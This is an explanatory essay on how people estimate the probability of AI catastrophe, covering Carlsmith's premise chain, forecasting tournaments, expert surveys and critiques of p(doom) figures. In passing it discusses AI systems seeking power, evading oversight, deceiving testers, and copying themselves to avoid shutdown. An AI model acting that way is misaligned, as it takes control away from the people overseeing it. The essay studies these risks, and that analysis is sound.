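Yudkowsky has argued that people who estimate a probability by multiplying the probabilities of many stages tend to get an answer that is too low. He calls this the multiple stage fallacy. One cause is that most people don't like giving very high probabilities. If six steps each have a 95% chance, the chance of all six is about 74%. A cautious person who gives each step 80% gets 26%, and could make almost anything look unlikely by adding more steps.

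People also find it difficult to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Suppose controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be very hard or fairly easy, and that two steps towards disaster each have a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step has a 50% chance on its own, and someone who multiplies those figures gets 25%. But if the first step happens, control is probably hard, so the chance of the second rises to 82% and the correct figure for both is 41%.

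Carlsmith knew of these problems and tried to correct for them. He gave the fourth premise 65% because he thought the second and third, if true, made serious failures much more likely. In an appendix, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, as he acknowledged, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

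He also pointed out that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen. Some events do need many conditions, and someone who guesses the conclusion's probability directly may forget about them. So the fallacy is a reason to check each probability more carefully, but it doesn't show that 5% is too low.

A survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) gives a rough idea of how much difference multiplying makes. Alex Bates, a health economist, asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to suppose that somebody had invented artificial general intelligence (AGI). They estimated the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI directly and also gave probabilities for six steps like Carlsmith's. The average direct estimate was 23.2%, while the product of the averages for the six steps was 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the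 figures were 39.1% and 29.6%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gave lower answers than direct guesses, but only by about a fifth in the whole group and a quarter among the experts. The gap could mean that working through the steps made people's estimates too low or that their direct guesses were too high. It would probably have been larger if the respondents had not answered all the questions in one sitting, since they may have tried to make their answers match.

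Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares accepted Carlsmith's conclusion that the risk was at least 5%, but in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he called the number "much too low". He thought it more natural to see the danger as something that could happen in many ways than as a chain of steps that must all occur.

### What the chain leaves out

Carlsmith acknowledged that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises were false. Researchers might build APS systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident. A system that lacked one of the three abilities might also seek power. He therefore called his estimate a lower bound. But it is a lower bound only if his six probabilities are right, and someone who thinks 40% is far too high for the third premise can reasonably reach an estimate below 5%.

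He also left out any catastrophe that doesn't centre on misaligned power-seeking, so his 5% is not an estimate of the total risk from AI. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* warns that a chain built from one failure story can miss important dangers, and describes several. In one, someone gets around a model's safeguards, or obtains a leaked copy, and uses its scientific knowledge for a terrorist attack. In another, a model trained to imitate people imitates an angry and dangerous one. In a third, a shock puts AI systems in conditions unlike their training, and they fail. This resembles the breakdowns in Christiano's second story, except that the failures aren't caused by systems seeking influence.

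The essay also points out that if one person's mistake is enough to cause a catastrophe, avoiding it requires the mistake to be obvious to everyone who could make it. This matters for Carlsmith's third and fourth premises, which depend partly on how careful developers are. If each of 20 developers had an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. An estimator who pictured only a typical developer would miss this, though Carlsmith did expect less responsible developers to go first.

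Sienicki and Sienicki account for omitted routes by adding a second term. They split the total probability into the probability of existential outcomes that involve a specified catastrophe and the probability of those that don't, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. This makes the omission explicit, but someone still has to estimate the second term.

Carlsmith had two further doubts, which mostly point towards a lower figure. His argument felt to him like a very specific vision of the future, and he thought such visions generally turn out wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts in his probabilities, though he couldn't say exactly how.

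### Many probabilities for each step

Bates ran his survey for an essay contest in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, invited people to change its mind about AI risk. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at about 15% if someone invented AGI. Bates argued that the best single estimate was about 1.6%. He looked for published models that gave a probability for each step and found eleven, but they were Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it that used more or less the same steps. He therefore assumes Carlsmith's structure and examines what follows when people are unsure of the numbers.

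He borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to explain why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the picks, and did this 5,000 times. Many of the results were very low, because one low pick makes the whole product low and no high pick can raise it again. Four picks of 60% and one of 10% give about 1.3%, and a sixth pick of 100% would leave that unchanged.

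A two-step example shows how the mean can be much higher than the typical result. Suppose half the respondents give each step 90% and the other half give it 10%. Picking one answer at random for each step gives four equally likely products: 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Their mean is 25%, the same as multiplying the two averages of 50%, but three of the four results are 9% or lower. Using the spread of answers instead of the averages leaves the mean unchanged, but shows that the 81% result accounts for most of it.

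Bates found the same lopsided pattern. Just over half of his 5,000 simulated results were below 3%, while about 5% of them were 50% or higher. He summarized them with the geometric mean of the odds. He divided each probability by one minus itself to get its odds, multiplied all the odds together, took the 5,000th root, and converted the answer back into a probability. That gave 1.6%, whereas the ordinary mean was about 9.7%. The earlier figure of 18.7% was higher still because Bates had also averaged the respondents' answers by odds, which for these questions gives higher figures than a simple average.

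The averaging method is the weakest part of the argument. If an insurer covers a large number of machines, half with a 2% chance of breaking down this year and half with a 50% chance, about 26% will break down. The geometric mean of the odds gives 12.5%, and an insurer who set premiums by that figure would soon go out of business. Bates's own results have the same problem. If 5% of the possible worlds carry a risk of at least 50%, those worlds contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, which is already more than 1.6%.

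Geometric averaging is easier to justify when several forecasters disagree about the same event, and the spread in Bates's data did come from disagreement between people. But nobody had made the 5,000 results as forecasts. Most of them combined answers from several respondents, who might have found the combination absurd. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to align may also think it will be easy to contain, and picking answers at random removes that correlation. Bates acknowledged that his method works badly when the steps are related like this. He also thought the full spread mattered more than the 1.6%, and accepted that people could argue for a different average.

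Bates advised funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk is low or high, and this advice doesn't depend on which average is right. If a house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year, the owner should buy good insurance. But if the 10% is an average over houses with safe wiring and houses with terrible wiring, the owner should first call an electrician to find out which kind it is. Bates suggested studying whether people could contain a misbehaving AGI, since experts gave a 76% chance that it would go on to disempower humanity and the full group gave 57%.

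The survey measured how much 42 people disagreed. However, he described low results as "low-risk worlds", as though it had measured how many possible worlds are safe. If all 42 had shared the same mistake, the spread would have been narrow and the answer still wrong.

### Starting from survival

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten us (technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research that would make it so (cultural plateau). If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity (alignment). If alignment fails, people might still be able to detect and disable any system that tried (oversight).

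Humanity is destroyed in this model only if all four fail. Estimating the risk therefore means multiplying the chance that each story fails, given that the ones before it have failed:

| Chance that each story fails | Chance that humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 66% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 10% | 0.01% |

As with Carlsmith's premises, moderate differences at each step multiply into a very large difference at the end. The pessimist in the first row thinks destruction 6,561 times as likely as the optimist in the last row does. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly give this figure as the ratio between their chances of survival, which are 99.99% for the optimist and 34% for the pessimist, a ratio of only about three.

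They start with survival because critics can easily call any story of doom speculative. They want optimists to say which survival story they rely on, and they argue that each one faces its own difficulties. Money and talent are pouring into AI, so a technical barrier can't be taken for granted. A ban would require countries and companies that are racing one another to agree. Powerful systems may compete with people for resources, and oversight would have to keep working for thousands of years.

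The paper concludes that the chance of destruction is significant, say at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance still gives extremely powerful AI a 20% chance. To keep the overall risk under 5%, that person needs at least 75% confidence that alignment or oversight would succeed. This is a fair challenge to anyone who calls the risk negligible, but some people have that much confidence in alignment or oversight, and others would give the plateaus more than 80%.

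The stories can also interfere with one another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. An estimator who treated oversight and a ban as separate layers of protection would miss that successful oversight made a ban less likely.

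An estimate that starts from survival has the same arithmetic form as Carlsmith's. Carlsmith's catastrophe happens only if six premises are all true, and Cappelen and colleagues' happens only if four survival stories all fail, so in both cases humanity escapes if any one condition isn't met. Framing the question around survival shifts the burden of proof and may lead people to give different numbers. Carlsmith included a version of his own argument in terms of survival, and it gave about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe, which agrees with his estimate for the catastrophe itself.

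The estimate changes much more when someone lists the things that must all go right for humanity to survive, which is closer to how Soares sees the problem. A person who has no idea about any of these questions and answers 50% every time would put the risk at 1.6% with Carlsmith's six premises and 6.25% with the four survival stories. If survival had four requirements, and failing any one of them were fatal, the risk would be about 94% with the same answers.

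Which list is right depends on whether a single success would be enough to save humanity or a single failure enough to destroy it. A permanent scientific barrier would be enough by itself, but oversight has to work on every dangerous system, every year. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing fatally each year, humanity would have about a 14% chance of lasting 2,000 years. So the survival story that relies on oversight, one of the four, requires a very long list of things to all go right.

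Anyone using these methods can try more than one and compare the answers. A person who accepts Carlsmith's original numbers and also gives each survival story an even chance will put the risk at about 5% by 2070 and about 6% over the next few thousand years. The two figures differ somewhat in scope, since Cappelen and colleagues include deliberate misuse and exclude cases where AI systems merely hold political power over people. Together, they would still imply that most of the risk falls before 2070, and a person who doesn't believe that has reason to revise some of the numbers.

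## Asking experts and forecasters for the probability: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Carlsmith's 5% was one person's judgement, and Bates's 42 respondents answered a questionnaire in one sitting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasting, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). A larger group worked on similar questions from June to October, with prizes for doing it well. The tournament covered nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and AI. Of the 169 participants, 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The Institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether people skilled at short-range forecasting tended to hold a particular view of the long-range dangers.

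### How to reward a forecast for 2100

Participants first forecast alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a report that uses the tournament's forecasts of biological disasters, superforecasters then discussed the 59 questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone forecast again. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts. The merged groups debated the questions again, and participants revised their individual forecasts.

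A prize for accuracy works well when a question resolves in two years, but it is useless for a question about extinction by 2100, because most of the forecasters will be dead by then and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed a substitute called reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters try to predict one another's judgements. Each participant gives a probability and also predicts what the other forecasters will say, and the organisers can score the second answer as soon as the round closes. If the others' median is 0.4%, a prediction of 0.5% beats one of 5%. The hope is that a group of careful people will come close to the best available answer, so that anyone trying to predict the group has to think carefully about the question too. The tournament paid bonuses to people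 who predicted others well and also wrote persuasive arguments.

The obvious weakness of this scoring is that a forecaster who shares the group's mistakes will score well. The Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the people who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The scoring could produce this result even if the low probabilities were wrong, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. In a tournament where most answers are low, people with low answers will therefore usually guess the others' answers correctly. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were.

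### Five months without agreement

The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table below shows the median answers for 2100. In the two AI rows, the expert figures come from AI experts.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
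| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' probability of human extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups differed by more percentage points on AI than on any other danger, and they came closest on nuclear war. These forecasts cover only extinction, while Carlsmith also counts as a catastrophe a future in which people survive but AI systems hold all the power, so the experts' 3% can't be compared directly with his 5%.

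According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were supposed to lead them to converge on good predictions. They did not converge, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that few people changed their minds, even among the most active. The format may partly explain this. Participants who commented on the announcement remembered a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hasty notes, and feedback that took more than a week to arrive. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters.

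The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Four of the seven earlier estimates of AI risk in the briefing material were exactly 5%. Some participants copied Carlsmith's chain of premises and put in their own numbers, so the experts' 3% is not fully independent of his work. But the superforecasters had read the same material and gave much lower estimates, so the briefing alone can't explain the gap between the two groups.

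Part of the gap came from different expectations about AI. One participant recalled that many superforecasters saw the recent progress as more of the hype that had led to earlier disappointments. But in a separate survey, when the Institute asked superforecasters to suppose that somebody would build artificial general intelligence or something equally transformative by 2070, their median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 rose only from 0.225% to 1%. Most of them evidently thought that humanity would survive even if the technology arrived.

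### Looking for an event that would change minds

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the worried experts put it at 20%. They read each other's arguments and looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. Neither side changed its estimate much. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between their estimates.

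The two sides were much closer when they considered the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. This question covered a wider range of outcomes as well as a longer period, so the sceptics may not simply have expected the same catastrophe after 2100. Still, their tiny probability for this century didn't mean they thought AI harmless.

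An early event can settle an argument only if the two sides expect different things to happen, but the tournament participants most and least worried about AI gave similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for better questions. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, and asked each to name earlier events that would substantially change their probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100. The answers formed a tree. On the branch where the first event happens, the expert gives a new probability and names a further event that would change it again. The interviews produced 75 questions.

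A good question needs an uncertain answer as well as a large effect on the forecast. Suppose someone puts extinction at 5%, and would raise that to 15% if a certain event happened by 2030. If the event has a 20% chance, the estimate must fall to 2.5% if it doesn't happen, since 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5. On average the estimate will move by four percentage points. A more frightening event, which would raise the estimate to 50% but has only a 1% chance, makes a worse test because it would move the estimate by only 0.9 points on average.

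McCaslin and colleagues had eight superforecasters judge how informative the questions were. The average tree question resolving in 2030 was about nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Eight people is a very small sample, and they could report only how much they expected to change their minds. Someone who says in 2024 that an event would triple their estimate may find a reason not to triple it when the event happens.

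### Accuracy so far

Some of the tournament's questions have now resolved. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Institute's summary of the results, covers 38 of the 172 questions. The total of 172 apparently counts different dates for the same question separately. AI progress was the biggest surprise. For each of the four outcomes below, the experts had given what happened a higher probability than the superforecasters had, though neither group had thought it likely.

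| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test across many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' greater accuracy on the four AI results is weak evidence that they are more likely to be right about extinction too. The four results are close to being a single result, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have missed all of them. The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, and there they were further from the truth. They thought machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the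 superforecasters said 0.32 million and the real figure was 0.01 million. A habit of expecting technology to move fast would explain both the experts' success on AI and their failure on carbon removal.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were nearly equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. As individuals, though, they didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a good deal, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

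The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each person's short-range accuracy with their long-range forecasts. The correlations were all close to zero, so the accuracy scores are no reason to prefer 3% to 0.38% or the other way round. Given the misses on AI, anyone whose low figure depended on slow progress should raise it. But the superforecasters' answer was 1% when they assumed transformative AI, which suggests that many would still give a much lower figure than the experts.

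More questions will resolve in 2030. The Institute has also set up a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In May and June 2026 it asked the panel for separate forecasts for a slow-progress world, where AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and a fast-progress world, where it matches or surpasses the best humans by then. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 (again, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years) at 2% in the slow world and 10% in the fast one. In the fast world, the experts' median for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%.

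The panel also forecast much smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. So superforecasters don't give low answers to every question about AI. Their doubts in 2022 seem to have been about whether AI would go from causing serious accidents to ending humanity.

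### A different question, a different number

The largest wording effect the Institute has reported came from a survey of the public it ran alongside the tournament. The median probability of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X".

The two versions also gave different example probabilities, which may explain some of the difference. One reader suggested that people see percentages in election forecasts, where most values lie between 5% and 95%, and odds in lotteries, where the probabilities are tiny. An Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought that tournament participants would be less affected, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is reasonable, but an effect a thousandth as large as the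 public's would still be a factor of 750, enough to turn 3% into 1 in 25,000. Without the same comparison among experts, it is hard to say how much of their 3% is due to being asked for a percentage.

The most widely quoted figures on AI extinction come from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group. The first, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports, asked machine-learning researchers about the long-run effects of AI that could outperform humans at every task. They divided 100% among five outcomes, and the median for the worst, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts also gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results:

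- When the question asked about "future AI advances" causing this outcome, the median was 5%.
- When it asked about humans being unable to control future AI systems, and this causing the outcome, the median was 10%.
- When it asked about future AI advances causing the outcome within the next 100 years, the median was 5%.

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could end in extinction, so the answer about losing control should have been no higher than the other answers without a deadline. Instead it was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the pattern resembles the conjunction fallacy. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a chance greater than 10%.

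Framing changed timelines even more. Respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, they gave 2116, although a reader might take these for nearly the same event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that researchers optimistic about the field's potential are more likely to answer.

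Others suspect a bias towards worried respondents. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people whom AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2023. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the existential-risk point of view for granted. Roughly one in seven of those invited replied, 2,778 researchers in total, and the views of the rest are unknown.

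The result can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event began, their median answer to a slightly altered version of the 2023 question was in the 40–60% band.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 language models from 33 developers the same question that researchers answered in 2023, five times each. The models' figure of 10% is twice the researchers' median. It is weak evidence about the danger, because language models learn from what people have written, including about these surveys.

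### What a median leaves out

On the 2023 question about future AI advances, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Nine people who answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 70% would have the same median and a mean of 16.4%. If the four highest answers were all 6% instead, the median would still be 5%, but the mean would drop to 3.6%. A newspaper that reported only the median would describe the two groups identically, even though the highest answer was 70% in one and 6% in the other.

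When forecasters split into two opposed camps, the median can be a number that none of them believes. In the Institute's collaboration, half the participants clustered far below 1% and the other half around 20%. The median for all 22 would probably have fallen between the two groups, and adding a few more sceptics would have lowered it sharply without anybody changing their mind.

Unlike the median, the mean reflects how high the highest answers are, which an insurer would have to consider, but a handful of careless answers can move it a long way. One XPT participant remembered a forecaster who estimated that fewer than 100 humans would ever live in the future. Answers like that have little effect on the median. Reporting the median, mean and spread together is much more useful than reporting any single figure. Critics also cite the spread when they argue that governments shouldn't base policy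 on these numbers.

People can also misread a panel by confusing what its members expect others to say with what they think will happen. Someone who expects 60% of a jury to vote guilty, for example, may be nearly certain that the defendant did it or that he didn't. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute revised one of its own reports after readers found an error over a question that asked panellists to predict the panel's views.

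### The trouble with p(doom)

AI researchers often call a person's estimate of the probability of disaster from AI their "p(doom)". The term doesn't specify what counts as doom, by what date, or under what conditions, and people who quote a figure often don't either.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which moves the deadline from about 2036 to about 2030. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no deadline in the cited statement. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if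 there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

For less severe harms, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 out of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a costly enough series of cyberattacks might count even if nobody died.

| Who | Outcome | By when | Condition | Probability |
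|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the XPT | Extinction | 2100 | None | 3% |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | None | 5% |
| LEAP experts | Death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 10% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Within a decade | None stated | Over 10% |
| Williams | Extinction | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
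| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Business as usual | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |

Converting one of these figures into another depends on beliefs the person may never have stated. A constant risk of 10% per decade would add up to about 54% by 2100. But someone who thinks nearly all the risk falls in the next ten years could give 10% for the decade and 11% for the century. Williams's 70% implies an overall chance of at least 35% if he thinks there is a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and at least 7% if he thinks there is a 90% chance of one.

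Some people who give these numbers don't claim to have calculated them. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but he also said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

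## The argument that these probabilities should not guide policy

If nobody knows how to estimate the chance that AI kills everyone, it is unclear why a government should act on anybody's estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that it shouldn't. Arvind Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton, where Sayash Kapoor is a doctoral candidate. Their argument has four premises:

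1. A forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic by counting similar past events, by deducing it from a reliable theory, or by appealing to personal judgement.
2. For human extinction from AI, there are no similar events to count and no reliable theory.
3. Personal judgement needs a track record behind it, and no track record can show skill at forecasting an event this rare.
4. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that doesn't depend on beliefs they could reasonably reject.

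Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't use these probabilities to justify restricting AI development. They object only to basing public policy on the numbers people have given so far. They don't mind academics or companies making such forecasts, and they accept that a one-off event can have a probability.

### Past cases and tested theories

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's crash risk might change by 20% depending on which drivers it counts as similar, but the estimate is still accurate enough for setting premiums. Political events are harder to estimate. No country had ever left the euro when Greece seemed about to in 2015, but Philip Tetlock, who studied forecasters for 20 years, points out that they could still learn from failed negotiations or withdrawals from other international agreements.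 Narayanan and Kapoor agree that politics allows such comparisons. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. In their view, we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalents for AI are calculations based on the assumption that a human-level system would need about as much computing as a human brain. These calculations depend on guesses about the brain and don't address loss of control.

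Defenders of forecasting reply that governments often have to judge events with no good precedent. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, but leaders still have to judge whether a particular step would lead to another nuclear attack. Probabilities can also be useful in unusual situations. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the pooled probability on Metaculus of an invasion before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% by 11 February, when some commentators were still saying there would be no invasion.

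Those forecasters could watch troops gathering at the border and knew of many earlier invasions. Their success shows that people can forecast an unusual event when they have plenty of evidence about it. For human extinction caused by AI, most of the evidence concerns the early steps, such as whether models deceive their testers, and almost none concerns the final ones.

### What a track record can show

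Narayanan and Kapoor support their third premise with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G does too, but never gives a probability below 1%. F is the better forecaster, but if the two answer different questions, it takes about a trillion forecasts before F is 95% likely to have the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it takes about a hundred million.

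These numbers are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either score. Looking only at the forecasts near zero would be even easier. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events. If 1% is right, there is only about a 5% chance that none happens. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call the habit of overestimating rare events "empirically undetectable".

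However, those 300 events would be things like dam failures and bank collapses, and someone who judges them well might still be bad at judging the risk of extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster who predicts elections accurately but then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Defenders of forecasting suggest testing forecasters on shorter-range questions about AI to find out who understands the technology. That test would be more relevant, but in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of extinction risk.

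Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and turns out to be wrong, so an unsure forecaster has reason to answer from the high end of their range. But a high answer can be correct, since someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should say about 5%, the average of the two.

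### Why the estimates are so far apart

In one survey, AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 billion. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that nothing limits how wrong such a guess can be, whereas someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it must be more than ten thousand and less than a few billion.

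Even good data may not make these probabilities reliable. Researchers listed over 13,000 terrorist attacks from a 50-year period and found a regular relationship between the number of deaths and the frequency of attacks. Extending that relationship to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists will cause human extinction in the next 50 years. But the relationship holds across three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, and the calculation extends it across another seven. If the trend curves slightly downward, the probability could be a thousand times lower.

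People also confuse ignorance with a moderate probability. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes gives a 5% chance of a giant eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano in the next 50 years, because he thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't happen. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 700 times lower. This mistake makes estimates too high, but others, such as expecting the future to resemble the present, make them too low, so a critic can't correct the numbers by moving them all in one direction.

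When people copy each other's estimates, the estimates look more reliable than they are. If a respected thinker says 5%, others may settle near that figure, and newcomers may take the agreement as evidence that it is right. titotal concludes that the numbers are more likely to confuse people than to inform them.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose an expert presents a careful argument that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe *if the argument is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is:

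P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The first half of the formula covers the case where the argument is sound, and the second half covers the case where it is flawed. Suppose an argument gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a million but has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the probability would be 1 in 1,000 if it were flawed. The overall probability is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 11 in a million. Over 90% of that comes from the second half, so the result depends mostly on how likely the catastrophe would be if the argument were flawed.

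| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.99 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 11 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | About 1,000 in a million |

Assuming a 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also give the example of a particle collider in New York, whose safety case relied partly on the Earth and the stars having survived similar natural collisions. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than assumed, because nobody could have observed the alternative. They corrected the argument and still found the risk to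 be tiny, so a flawed safety argument doesn't always mean there is danger.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to courts deciding whether a risky experiment may go ahead. It mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a number that no human argument is reliable enough to justify.

The formula makes it hard to justify confidence that AI is safe. Suppose someone argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million, but would put it at 10% if that argument were flawed. To keep the overall risk below 1 in 100,000, they would have to believe that the argument had less than about a 1 in 11,000 chance of being flawed. Few arguments about the future of a technology are that reliable. A second, independent argument would help, because then both would have to be flawed.

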